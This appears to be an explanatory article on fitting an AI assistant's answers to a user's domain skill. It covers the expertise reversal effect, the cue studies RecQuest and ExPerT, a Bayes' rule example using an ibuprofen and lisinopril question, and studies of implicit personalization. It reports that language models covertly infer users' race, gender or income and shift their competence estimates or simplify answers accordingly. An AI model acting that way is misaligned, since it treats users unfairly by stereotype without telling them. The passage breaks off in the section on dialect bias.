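# Matching the difficulty and register of an AI assistant's answers to the user's skill

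## What is matched to what: skill, difficulty and register

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in conversation, usually with a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of writing. Its users differ greatly in what they know. A nurse and a worried patient may ask about the same drug, and an explanation that suits one can be useless to the other. Matching an answer to its user means choosing the wording, detail and assumed background so that the user can follow the answer and act on it. A doctor or teacher can watch a person's face or ask what they do for a living, but an assistant often has only one short message to go on.

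Matching means fitting the difficulty and register of an answer to the user's domain skill, which is what the user knows and can do in the subject of the question. Difficulty is how much prior knowledge and effort the answer requires of its reader. Register is the answer's style, formal or casual, technical or everyday. A cue is anything in the conversation that bears on the user's domain skill. Skill varies by degrees, but one message gives enough evidence to distinguish only about three levels (novice, intermediate and expert). An assistant underestimates users when it answers as if they knew less than they do, and overestimates them when it answers as if they knew more.

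### One question in two wordings

Take two invented messages to an assistant:

- Wording A: "can i take ibuprofen with my blood pressure pill lisinopril"
- Wording B: "On lisinopril 10 mg, last eGFR 58. OK to add ibuprofen for a week?"

Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that lowers blood pressure by blocking an enzyme in the hormone system that narrows blood vessels. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a common type of painkiller. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate from a blood test, estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood. It is usually above 90 in healthy young adults.

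Both people want to know whether the two drugs can be taken together. B's writer knows the dose, remembers a kidney result and sees that it matters here, while A's writer knows the pill's name and what it treats. Even so, B's writer could be a patient who reads her own lab reports rather than a clinician, and A's could be a pharmacist typing in a hurry rather than a layperson. Estimating skill from cues like these is hard, and harder if it is unclear what is being estimated.

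### Domain skill and its lookalikes

Skill is specific to a subject, which can be very narrow. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, a review of research on teaching beginners and advanced learners, Kalyuga (2007) treats expertise narrowly, as "the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks". By that standard, a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

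Schooling is a poor guide to what a user knows about a subject. A professor of medieval history may never have heard of eGFR, while a man who left school at fifteen and has had kidney disease since then can probably recite his last six results. General intelligence and fluency in English are also poor guides. A message full of grammatical mistakes may come from a cardiologist who trained in Portuguese. She might welcome short sentences and common verbs, but she does not need ACE inhibitors explained.

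Confidence is harder to interpret as a sign of skill, because experts have some reason to be sure of themselves. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared how confident people were when they were right and when they were wrong, in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were generally less overconfident than nonexperts, though their judgments of their own knowledge still had systematic flaws. If this carries over to chat messages, a confident tone is weak evidence of skill and may even suggest less of it.

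The user's goal and available time are also separate from skill, and they can change from one message to the next. A hospital pharmacist with a patient waiting at the counter may want one plain line, while a novice writing a school report on blood pressure may want three pages. An assistant that gives every expert a long, technical answer will give the pharmacist the wrong kind of answer even if it has judged her skill correctly.

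### What an answer can vary

An answer's register, difficulty, amount of information, and substance (what it asserts and advises) can all change from reader to reader. These properties are easy to confuse because they tend to change together. But a casual sentence can be very hard to understand, such as "The NSAID shuts off the prostaglandins propping your afferent arteriole open, so filtration tanks", and a formal one can be easy, such as "Patients should not take this medicine with alcohol".

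The amount of text and its difficulty can also vary independently. RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), the official US label from one supplier of the drug, gives the same warning about NSAIDs at two lengths. The ten-word summary at the front reads "Increased risk of renal impairment and loss of antihypertensive efficacy", and the full section has about seventy words. The short version is no easier than the long one, and a patient who does not know that "renal" refers to the kidneys will learn little from either.

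A user's skill is a reason to change an answer's register, difficulty and amount, but not its substance. The answers to A and B may still differ in substance, because B contains a medical fact as well as a cue to the writer's skill. In the label's advice about the drug aliskiren, RemedyRepack counts a filtration rate below 60 as renal impairment, and B reports 58. Poor kidney function is one of the conditions that make NSAIDs riskier with lisinopril. The writer of B should therefore get firmer advice, and so should a complete novice who reported the same number. The writer of A has given no number, so the assistant has to either name the risk groups plainly enough for the writer to recognise themselves, or ask.

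From the label's section on NSAIDs, and from the plain fact of what ibuprofen is, comes a list of what any correct answer to either wording must contain:

1. Ibuprofen is an NSAID, and NSAIDs interact with lisinopril.
2. Taking the two together can worsen kidney function, in some cases as far as acute kidney failure.
3. The people at risk are the elderly, people who are short of fluid (including those on diuretics, or "water tablets") and people whose kidneys already work poorly.
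4. The kidney effects usually reverse.
5. Anyone on both drugs needs periodic checks of kidney function.
6. NSAIDs can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure.

The ten-word summary would fail as an answer because it leaves out items 3, 4 and 5. The label doesn't support a flat "no" or a "yes, a week is fine", because RemedyRepack does not list NSAIDs among the drugs that patients must never combine with lisinopril, and its section on NSAIDs sets no safe number of days. The company writes for prescribers, so an answer to a patient also has to turn "monitor renal function" into something a patient can do, such as asking the doctor or pharmacist whether a blood test is due. An answer may add to the list, for example by suggesting another painkiller.

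### Why the match matters

An assistant that explained everything to everybody would suit novices, but experiments in education suggest that experts often do worse than they would if they could simply skim the explanations they don't need. Teaching methods that help novices lose their advantage, and sometimes do harm, as learners come to know more about the subject. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

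Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, tested this with a 22-line speech from *Othello*. Half their readers got the original verse alone, and the other half got it with a modern English explanation under every line. Everyone had seven minutes to read the text, rated its difficulty from 1 (extremely easy) to 9 (extremely difficult), and answered ten questions, seven about details and three about the whole passage. The novices were 20 tenth-year pupils at a Sydney school who knew little or nothing of the play. The experts were 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who were working on Shakespeare at the time. The researchers used a pre-test to form groups with equal knowledge of the play.

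| Average result | Novices, with notes | Novices, verse only | Experts, with notes | Experts, verse only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail questions (out of 10) | 5.50 | 3.20 | 6.00 | 8.36 |
| Whole-passage questions (out of 12) | 5.40 | 3.40 | 4.91 | 9.55 |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 9) | 3.70 | 5.40 | 6.55 | 1.73 |

On every measure, the notes helped the pupils and hurt the professionals. Afterwards the researchers asked the professionals what they had been thinking. Seven of the eleven who had read the notes described checking them against their own reading of the verse, and seven said the notes had broken their flow.

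There is some reason to doubt the size of the harm. On the whole-passage questions, experts with notes scored slightly below schoolchildren with notes, which is hard to believe as a measure of how well they understood a play they worked on for a living. The notes also reduced the speech's many meanings to one interpretation, which gave experts something to disagree with. The notes were deliberately hard to skip, because the layout ran them together with the verse so that novices would read both. An assistant's reply can keep explanations separate so that experts can skip them.

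Kalyuga explains the effect in terms of working memory, the small store that holds what people are thinking about. Long-term memory contains schemas, organised chunks of knowledge that let a person handle many details as one item. Novices have no schema for the task, so without guidance they fall back on trial and error, which fills working memory. Experts already have the schema, so if they also get a full explanation, they spend effort reconciling it with what they know.

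In educational psychology, an aptitude-treatment interaction exists when the effect of a teaching method (the treatment) depends on some characteristic of the learner (the aptitude). If G(s) is the gain that explanations bring a reader of skill s, that is, the score with explanations minus the score without, there is an interaction whenever G changes with s. For the whole-passage questions on *Othello*, G was 5.40 − 3.40 = +2.00 for novices and 4.91 − 9.55 = −4.64 for experts. The change of sign matters to a writer because if G merely shrank as skill rose and stayed above zero, the explained version would be best for everybody, and an assistant would gain nothing from guessing the reader's skill, apart from saving experts some reading time.

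In most of the dozens of comparisons in Kalyuga's review, the effect for experts is negative. Some followed the same people over time, which removes the worry that actors and schoolchildren differ in more than their knowledge of Shakespeare. For example, trainees studying electrical wiring diagrams at first scored 1.67 standard deviations higher on an operation and troubleshooting test when the diagrams had text embedded in them. After intensive training, they scored 0.44 standard deviations lower with the text. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, summarises a recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better with more support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less.

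There are exceptions. In a lesson on how a pump works, both experts and novices learned more from an animated simulation than from a labelled diagram, though the advantage was smaller for experts. In a chemistry simulation, added pictures hindered knowledgeable pupils when there were two quantities to follow but helped all pupils when there were three, presumably because the harder version was demanding for everyone. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment with 93 statistics students, in which the reversal appeared when they had to transfer what they had learned but not when they only had to remember it. These are also studies of learning, whereas someone asking about ibuprofen mostly wants to make a decision. A needless explanation may only take them a few seconds to read, or it may make them stop reading before the warning about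 kidneys.

The case for matching is also strongest for prior knowledge. Early work on aptitude-treatment interactions looked at learning styles and personality too, but Kalyuga notes that stable results for aptitudes other than prior knowledge were much harder to find. He attributes this partly to the tests, which were designed to select people rather than to diagnose what they needed. The evidence for fitting an assistant's explanations to a user's personality is therefore much weaker.

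An explanation that is too simple can hurt learning about as much as one that is too advanced. *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2007) studied 45 pairs of people who talked over the web. In each pair, a computer expert explained internet technology to a layperson, and the researchers manipulated what the expert believed about the layperson's knowledge. The experts adjusted their explanations to fit that belief. Laypeople learned less when the expert had overestimated or underestimated their knowledge, and the two errors did similar damage. Overestimated laypeople more often asked questions that showed they had not understood, while underestimated ones mostly asked for information the expert had left out. The match mattered even though all the listeners were laypeople, whom an assistant might group together as novices.

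### The curse of knowledge

Knowledgeable speakers are especially prone to overestimating what their listeners know. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, so they assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to others. This is called the curse of knowledge.

Schemas may explain why experts leave steps out of their explanations. Kalyuga describes skipping intermediate steps as a typical sign of expertise, and speakers can easily leave out steps they no longer notice taking. For a prescriber, "NSAID on an ACE inhibitor, check renal function" is a single thought. The writer of A would need to know that ibuprofen is an NSAID, that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, that "renal" means kidney and that the check is a blood test, and the prescriber may not notice that the sentence depends on any of these. An AI assistant has no memory of learning pharmacology to lose touch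 with, but it learned to write from text by people with this blind spot, including drug labels, so its default answer may well assume as much knowledge as theirs do.

The curse of knowledge explains why experts overestimate laypeople, but Wittwer and colleagues note that experts underestimate them too. Their experiment gives some reason for optimism about both errors. The experts could adjust their explanations once they had a picture of the listener, even a false one, but they lacked an accurate picture.

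## Estimating skill from what a user writes

People can often tell how much a stranger knows about a subject by hearing them talk about it. In *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices* (1987), the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark had pairs of people, some of whom knew New York and some of whom did not, arrange pictures of the city's landmarks by talking about them. Within a few exchanges, the partners had judged each other's expertise and adjusted their words to match. Someone who knew the city could call a building by its name if their partner knew the city too, and otherwise described what the building looked like.

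Names are a good cue because people can't easily produce one they don't know. A listener's response to a name is also informative. Someone who hears "Rockefeller Center" and picks the right picture probably knows New York, while someone who asks whether it is the tall one in the middle probably doesn't. Partners also build up shared ways of referring to things. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe two people who needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure the first time they discussed it, and four words and two turns by the sixth time. An assistant has no such exchanges to draw on when it receives a stranger's first message.

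Judging someone's knowledge from a few written words is similar to what an assistant has to do. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to describe pictures from subjects such as basketball and classic rock, and tested them with 30 multiple-choice questions on each subject. Another 160 people then read two writers' descriptions of the same pictures and guessed which writer had scored higher. The typical description was seven words long. The judges were right 65% of the time after reading one description from each writer, and 74% after twelve. Even someone who knew the writers' scores on half the questions could have predicted which writer scored higher on the other half only 79% of the time, so 74% is close to the best possible result.

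An assistant has a harder job than these judges because it has to place one person on a scale rather than pick the more knowledgeable of two. The researchers had also told the writers to reveal any specific knowledge they had, while someone asking about ibuprofen just wants an answer and may not mention what they know.

### Early programs

Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1970s. In 1979 Elaine Rich described Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian would. Grundy asked users to describe themselves in a few words, which triggered what Rich called stereotypes, sets of assumptions about what a kind of reader tends to like. Each assumption had a certainty rating, so Grundy could revise it when a user turned down a book. Stereotypes let a program make reasonable guesses from very little evidence, though Rich's were mostly about taste rather than skill.

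David Chin applied the idea to knowledge in the 1980s with KNOME, part of a Berkeley program that answered questions about the Unix operating system. KNOME graded users as novice, beginner, intermediate or expert, and facts as simple, mundane, complex or esoteric. A user who showed knowledge of a complex fact was probably at least intermediate, so KNOME could treat the simple facts and most of the mundane ones as known and leave them out of its answer. A question about a simple fact suggested that the user was less skilled.

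For the ibuprofen question, a designer might grade "ibuprofen is a painkiller" as simple, "ibuprofen is an NSAID" as mundane and "eGFR measures how well the kidneys filter" as complex. The writer of B would count as at least intermediate, and the program would assume that she knows what an NSAID is. But a kidney patient may learn the complex fact years before the mundane one, so KNOME's method suits subjects whose facts people learn in roughly the same order. A language model doesn't need hand-written grades, but it makes the same assumption about order whenever it infers from one difficult word that the user knows the easier ones.

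### Which cues are worth most

Some cues are much stronger evidence of domain skill than others, and the table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest. Bower and colleagues measured detail, errors and length, but the other cues are placed by judgement.

| Cue | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of a term | Giving an eGFR of 58 as a reason for caution | A patient may know this one number well and little else |
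| Follow-up question | "What does renal mean?" | The user may be asking on behalf of someone else |
| Specific question | Giving the dose and asking about one week | The user may have copied the details from a packet |
| Stated role | "I'm a nurse" | The nurse may work in a distant field, or the claim may be false |
| Error of fact | "Paracetamol is an NSAID, right?" | Experts make slips, especially when typing fast |
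| Mere mention of a term | "My doctor said something about ACE inhibitors" | The user has met the term but may not understand it |
| Length | Three paragraphs of background | Long messages may come from worry or from habit |

Using a term is better evidence of skill than mentioning it, because anyone can paste a term in. "Does the cough mean I should switch from an ACE inhibitor to an ARB?" shows that the writer knows a dry cough is a common side effect of the drug and ARBs are the usual substitute, while "What is an ACE inhibitor?" shows no such knowledge. The writer of the first question may still have read this on a website five minutes earlier.

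Bower and colleagues counted a statement as specific if it went beyond what anyone could see in the picture, so "Stephen King" counted but "long hair" did not. Writers who scored above 90% on the test made about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50% (1.68 per description against 0.55). Across all writers, test score had a correlation of 0.45 with specific statements but only 0.10 with length. Length also varies between kinds of expert. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, a study of how people describe smells and flavours, wine experts gave long descriptions and coffee experts gave short ones.

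A method that estimates skill from the detail in a message can underestimate experts who write tersely. A pharmacist who types "ibuprofen with lisinopril ok?" leaves out what she knows because the question doesn't need it. People don't always display their knowledge even when it would help. In the experiments in *What's in a Name?*, players learned something about their partners' knowledge from whether they named things or described them, but partners sometimes described things whose names they knew.

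Errors turn out to be a subtler cue than they look. Knowledgeable writers made about as many false statements as the others did, partly because people who say more have more chances to be wrong. To separate the two effects, Bower and colleagues fitted a model of the odds that writer A knows more than writer B:

log odds = w₀ + 0.22 × (n_A − n_B) − 0.26 × (m_A − m_B)

Here w₀ is a constant, n is the number of specific statements a writer made, true or false, and m is the number of false ones. A true detail adds 0.22, which multiplies the odds by about 1.25. A false detail counts in both n and m, so it adds 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04, which leaves the odds only slightly lower than if the writer had offered no detail.

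The human judges could use errors only if they noticed them. Judges who knew little about a subject gave writers credit for false details, while knowledgeable judges mostly did not. Large language models have extensive pharmacology knowledge, so they should be able to perform like the knowledgeable judges.

A follow-up question about a basic term is some of the clearest evidence that a user lacks basic knowledge of a subject, but it comes only after the first answer. An assistant whose first answer is too advanced is more likely to get such questions, as the experts in Wittwer and colleagues' experiment did, and can then correct itself. Cues to a user's age, sex or origin, however, suggest domain skill mainly through stereotypes.

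### RecQuest: skill measured by a test

Two studies from 2026 tried to turn such cues into an automatic estimate, with very different results. For *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) built a shopping game. Each player read a short story, such as one about volunteering to photograph birds at a nature reserve, then had up to 15 minutes to find the one product that fitted it by chatting with a shopping assistant. The products were bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes and smartwatches. The stories described needs without naming features, so players had to work out, for example, that photographing distant birds requires a long zoom. Players who found the right product earned a £1 bonus.

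The researchers collected 515 conversations of about ten turns each. Before playing, each person rated themselves as a novice, intermediate or expert on the product, then judged 30 factual statements about it as true or false.

Self-rated and tested knowledge were only weakly related, and some people who called themselves intermediates or experts did badly on the test. Kostric and colleagues checked which measure predicted success in the game. Among the top fifth of test scorers, 40.4% found the right product, against 35.9% of the bottom fifth. Self-ratings showed the opposite pattern, with self-described novices succeeding 44.4% of the time and self-described experts 36.4%. The researchers concluded that self-ratings were misleading and used test scores from then on.

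Choosing the test over self-ratings was sensible, but the success rates only weakly support that choice. Each fifth contains only about 100 people, and a gap of 4.5 points between groups of that size often arises by chance. A better reason to prefer the test is that a self-rating mixes knowledge with confidence. Even so, a test of 30 statements about smartwatches is a rough measure, and the "experts" were only the best fifth of the people who signed up.

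Experts in the game mentioned an average of 9.01 specific attributes per conversation, such as "disc brakes", compared with 6.80 for novices. Novices used more general words, such as "good", "comfort" and "recommend", and asked more clarifying questions. Experts also sent slightly more messages (10.68 compared with 9.87) and longer ones (17.3 words compared with 14.0). Multiplying these averages gives about 185 words per expert and 138 per novice, so both groups named roughly 4.9 attributes per hundred words. Experts may therefore have named more attributes mostly because they wrote more. The shared stories probably also narrowed the gap between the groups, because they gave everyone the same needs to talk about.

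Kostric and colleagues then asked two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, to place each player at one of three levels after reading the conversation. They told the models to judge the whole conversation at once, to list the player's technical phrases before judging, or to update an estimate turn by turn. They tested each instruction with and without three example conversations. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.49. Two smaller models they trained on 310 labelled conversations did slightly better on the remaining 205, at about 0.52.

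Since novices were the bottom fifth of test scorers and experts the top fifth, about 60% of players were intermediate. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered "intermediate" would be right about 60% of the time, more often than any of the models. The more accurate of the two trained models also strongly favoured the intermediate level.

Accuracy can be misleading when one group is so large, so the researchers also reported macro-F1. For each level, F1 combines the share of that level's users whom the model identifies with the share of its guesses at that level that are right. Macro-F1 is the average over the three levels. Always answering "intermediate" scores 0.25, because it identifies no novices or experts. Guessing at random, with 20% novice, 60% intermediate and 20% expert, scores about 0.33. The best model, Llama 3.3 instructed to list technical phrases first, scored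 0.38, only slightly better than random guessing. When the researchers added example conversations to the same instruction, its accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.21.

### ExPerT: skill measured by self-rating

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, got much better numbers. They recruited 40 people, mostly university students, from chemistry, computer science and business, and gave each of them 25 minutes per subject to research a topic by asking a chatbot questions. Before sending each question, participants rated their own knowledge of its topic as novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient or expert. Just over half of the 1,270 questions (651) came with a novice rating, and only 45 with an expert rating.

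GPT-4.1 then predicted each rating from the text of the question and from typing data, which included how long each key stayed down, the gaps between keys, the typing speed and the number of deletions. People who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly. The researchers measured the mean absolute error, the average number of levels between the predicted and actual rating. Predicting "novice" for an intermediate, for example, is an error of 2.

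| Method | Mean error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Text and typing together | 0.398 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Best of the earlier methods tested | 1.162 |

Always answering "novice" gives an average error of (245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.95, based on the number of questions at each level. Park and colleagues report a 65.7% cut in error compared with the best earlier method, but that method did worse than always answering "novice". Compared with that constant guess, the cut is about 58%, which is still large.

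Most of the improvement may come from the person's past ratings rather than from reading the question well. For each prediction, the model also received ten other questions from the same person, with that person's ratings. Park and colleagues instructed it to first work out the person's usual level from these examples, then move up or down by at most one level in most cases. A model could do well just by noticing that someone usually rates himself a novice in accounting, but the researchers did not report how well that simple rule would do alone. The error rose when the ten examples came from other people, and an assistant answering a stranger's first message has at best that much information.

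The contribution of typing is also uncertain. The text-only version had simpler instructions, without the steps for finding a usual level and adjusting it, so the difference between 0.488 and 0.398 may partly reflect better instructions. The researchers acknowledge that typing depends on fatigue, keyboards and motor impairments as well as knowledge. They also disabled copying and pasting, which real users do often. Recording keystrokes is a considerable intrusion for a gain of about a tenth of a level.

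A self-rated expert in computer science wrote "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling" and a related method. The text-only version rated this person a novice because the request was broad. The full version rated the person correctly, giving as reasons the steady typing of the technical terms and a similar question among the person's labelled examples. The typing-only version rated another participant proficient after she fluently typed a question about infrared and Raman spectroscopy, but she had called herself a beginner and was asking for an explanation of the terms.

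Park and colleagues also tested whether people prefer answers that fit their level. For each question, participants saw an ordinary answer and one written for their self-reported level, in random order and without labels. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the matched ones. Because the matched answers used the self-reported level, this gain doesn't measure how well the model estimates skill. A later study, with 16 of the same people and 522 questions, added answers written for the level the model predicted. Ordinary answers averaged 3.59, answers for the self-reported level 4.01, and answers for the predicted level 3.98. Small errors in the estimate seem to reduce satisfaction only a little, at least when the system has ten labelled examples to work from. The researchers compared satisfaction, but not understanding, between the two kinds of answer.

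### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies use different measures, but that explains only part of the gap. Park and colleagues also report macro-F1, and their method scored 0.61 on five levels, while the best model in RecQuest scored 0.38 on three. Park and colleagues' method recognised novices (F1 of 0.86) much better than experts (0.43), probably because it had so few expert questions to learn from.

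The labels are probably a larger part of the explanation. In RecQuest the model had to predict a test score that the player never mentioned and may not have been able to guess. In ExPerT it had to predict how people rated their own skill, given ten earlier examples of their ratings. People rate themselves fairly consistently, so ExPerT's task is easier, even if the ratings are wrong.

In ExPerT, though, participants' ratings of their own skill were mostly right. After the tasks, they took a nine-question quiz in each subject. Self-rated novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, and those who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7. A chemistry student knows that she hasn't studied accounting, but the RecQuest players were judging their knowledge of things like laptops and running shoes, which nearly everyone owns and few people have studied, so it was easier to misjudge how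 much they knew. Health may be more like laptops than accounting, since everyone has a body and most people have taken a painkiller.

The two studies also covered different ranges of skill. Students inside and outside their own field differ widely in skill, so the questions they ask will differ too. Even a perfect reader of conversations would struggle to tell apart shoppers whose scores on 30 statements differ only slightly.

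Both research teams used models that newer ones have since surpassed. A stronger model would probably read the cues better, but it can't detect knowledge that the message doesn't reveal. RecQuest's models had about ten turns to read and ExPerT's had ten labelled examples, so an assistant with one message and no history should expect to do worse than the same model would in either set-up. It is better off assigning a probability to each skill level than picking one.

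### Bayes' rule and wording B

Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It starts with how common each level is, called the prior, and multiplies it by how likely a person at that level is to produce the cue. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1:

P(level | cue) = P(level) × P(cue | level) ÷ Σ P(level′) × P(cue | level′)

The sum in the divisor runs over all three levels. In this example, the cue is the word "eGFR" in wording B. The priors below come from a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The chances of writing "eGFR" are invented for illustration.

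| Level | Prior | Chance of writing "eGFR" | Product | Estimate after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.087 | 0.54 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.161, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. An expert is twelve times as likely as a novice to write "eGFR", but there are about nine novices for every expert, so the two end up almost equally likely. The most likely level is intermediate, at 54%. An assistant that took the word as proof of expertise would be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

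These estimates depend on a guess that a novice has a 0.05 chance of writing "eGFR". The chance could be higher, because many people who take lisinopril have regular kidney tests, and some of them will quote the result without understanding it. If it were 0.15, the estimates would be 0.43, 0.39 and 0.19, and novice would become the most likely level. The prior may also be off, since people who ask about blood pressure drugs may not resemble Copilot's users in general.

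An assistant can also go wrong by treating cues as independent. Wording B also gives a dose, "10 mg". If the assistant treated the dose as a separate cue with the same three probabilities as "eGFR", the estimates would become 0.03, 0.49 and 0.48, nearly ruling out a novice. But a patient who copies a number from her lab report may well copy another from the pill bottle. The second number therefore adds much less evidence than the first, and an assistant that ignores this will become overconfident, especially with long messages full of pasted detail.

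The estimate also has to be able to fall. In RecQuest's turn-by-turn method, Kostric and colleagues let the model raise or keep its estimate but never lower it, because they wanted stable estimates. Suppose the writer of B reads the answer and asks, "What's an NSAID?" If the chances that a novice, an intermediate and an expert would ask this are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.005 (invented numbers), the question outweighs the lab result, and the estimates move from 0.20, 0.54 and 0.26 to 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01.

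Wording A, which doesn't mention eGFR, moves the estimate much less, because most novices and intermediates would leave the word out, as would many experts in a hurry. The probability of leaving it out is 0.95 for a novice, 0.70 for an intermediate and 0.40 for an expert. Updating the prior with these gives 0.72 for novice, 0.24 for intermediate and 0.03 for expert.

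## Keeping demographic stereotypes out of the estimate

Wording A says little about its writer's domain skill, but it has no capital letters and no question mark, and a reader may still form a picture of the person who typed it. A language model can do the same. It can infer sex and ethnic background from a name, race or region from a dialect, schooling from spelling, and age or culture from a hobby. If the model also associates people of that kind with knowing less about medicine, its guess about identity becomes a guess about skill:

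P(level | cue) = Σ P(level | group) × P(group | cue)

The sum runs over the groups that the writer might belong to. The formula describes a cue that is connected with skill only through a group, which makes the inference a stereotype. A model can make this inference without the two steps, because its training text may link a way of writing directly to words such as "ignorant". Researchers use the term implicit personalization for both a model's unannounced inference of who the user is and the resulting change in its answers.

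### Identity inferred from food and hobbies

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studies how such inferences arise, using 14,000 artificial conversations with three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The researchers built the user's messages from templates to control exactly what each user revealed. Each conversation opened with a greeting that either stated the user's age, gender, race or social class, or revealed none of these. In six further messages, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these topics were neutral, such as bread, and others fitted a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

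Neplenbroek and colleagues then examined the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text and recalculates at each layer. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one characteristic from those numbers, to predict the user's group. They trained the probes on the greetings alone, with a "no information" class for greetings that revealed nothing, and applied them again as the conversation went on. They also questioned the models directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for example by requesting a story about a festival from the user's own culture.

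When users had not stated their identity, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions. But after conversations about stereotypically Asian things, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Llama also set its festival story among Korean street food and K-pop.

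Stating an identity helped, but the probe still sometimes inferred a different one from the user's interests. When users gave their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another, the probe assigned Llama's users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The effect was stronger in Gemma. For its white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group only 24% to 39%. The exact percentages may be inaccurate, since a probe trained on greetings may misread conversations about other topics, such as soup, and Gemma's probe became more erratic even in neutral conversations.

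Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected part of the problem by steering, which means adding chosen numbers to a model's internal state while it runs. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added the result. By the end of the conversation, the models gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. When the constant was too large, the models answered with only the group's name. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. An assistant needs that neutral state when it reads a stranger's first message, so this kind of steering doesn't yet solve the problem in that case.

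### A direction for expertise

Inferring that a user is Asian or female does no harm to an estimate of skill unless the model also connects the group with skill. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for that connection. They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might use, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and one set for a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They averaged a model's internal state over each set and subtracted:

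e = (average state for expert sentences) − (average state for novice sentences)

The result, e, is a direction in the space of possible internal states. A prompt's expertise score, E = h · e / |e|, measures how far h, the model's internal state at the prompt's last word, lies along e. To steer the model, the researchers replaced h with h + αe, where a positive α pushes it towards treating the user as an expert and a negative α does the opposite.

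The tests used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with 100 career questions for each of 20 occupations. The difficulty measure averaged two readability formulas, which score a text from surface features such as sentence length, syllables per word and the share of uncommon words. In the two larger models, steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers and steering away lowered it, by amounts that varied with the occupation. But longer words can raise a readability score without requiring more knowledge. The expertise direction also comes from people describing their own experience, so it may represent claimed skill better than real skill.

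Fuentes and Mueller then added a short description of the user to each question, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", sometimes with an occupation. A relevant occupation raised the expertise score in nearly every field, as it should. Other attributes had mixed effects:

| Attribute | Internal expertise score | Reading level of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult or child | Higher for adults | Clear gap |
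| College graduate or not | Higher for graduates, except in Gemma-2-2B | Clear gap |
| High or low income | Varies by model and occupation | Higher for high income in most occupations |
| Race | Gaps in the Gemma models, in no consistent direction | Nearly flat |
| Gender | Varies by model and occupation | No significant gap |

The paper contradicts itself on race and gender. Its main text reports that both change the expertise score, but the caption of the main results figure reports no significant differences for either. The appendix mostly supports the text, with substantial gaps between combinations of race and gender, especially when the prompt named no occupation. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, Black and Hispanic women scored higher than other groups, and white men scored considerably lower. The caption does fit the reading levels, which barely changed. In a separate hiring task, the appendix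 also reports no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. Overall, race and gender appear able to shift the score in these models, but unevenly and often not in the direction a familiar stereotype would suggest.

Income matters more to users because it affected the answers. People who called themselves low-income tended to get simpler text about their own line of work. Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, so something other than the expertise direction was probably simplifying its answers. Naming the user's occupation generally narrowed the gaps in reading level, but it did not reliably narrow the gaps in the internal expertise score, which often widened in Gemma-2-9B.

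### Dialect

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice about speech with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They put tweets in African American English and in standard American English into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be", then compared the probabilities a model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". Some of the tweets were translations of each other, and no prompt mentioned race.

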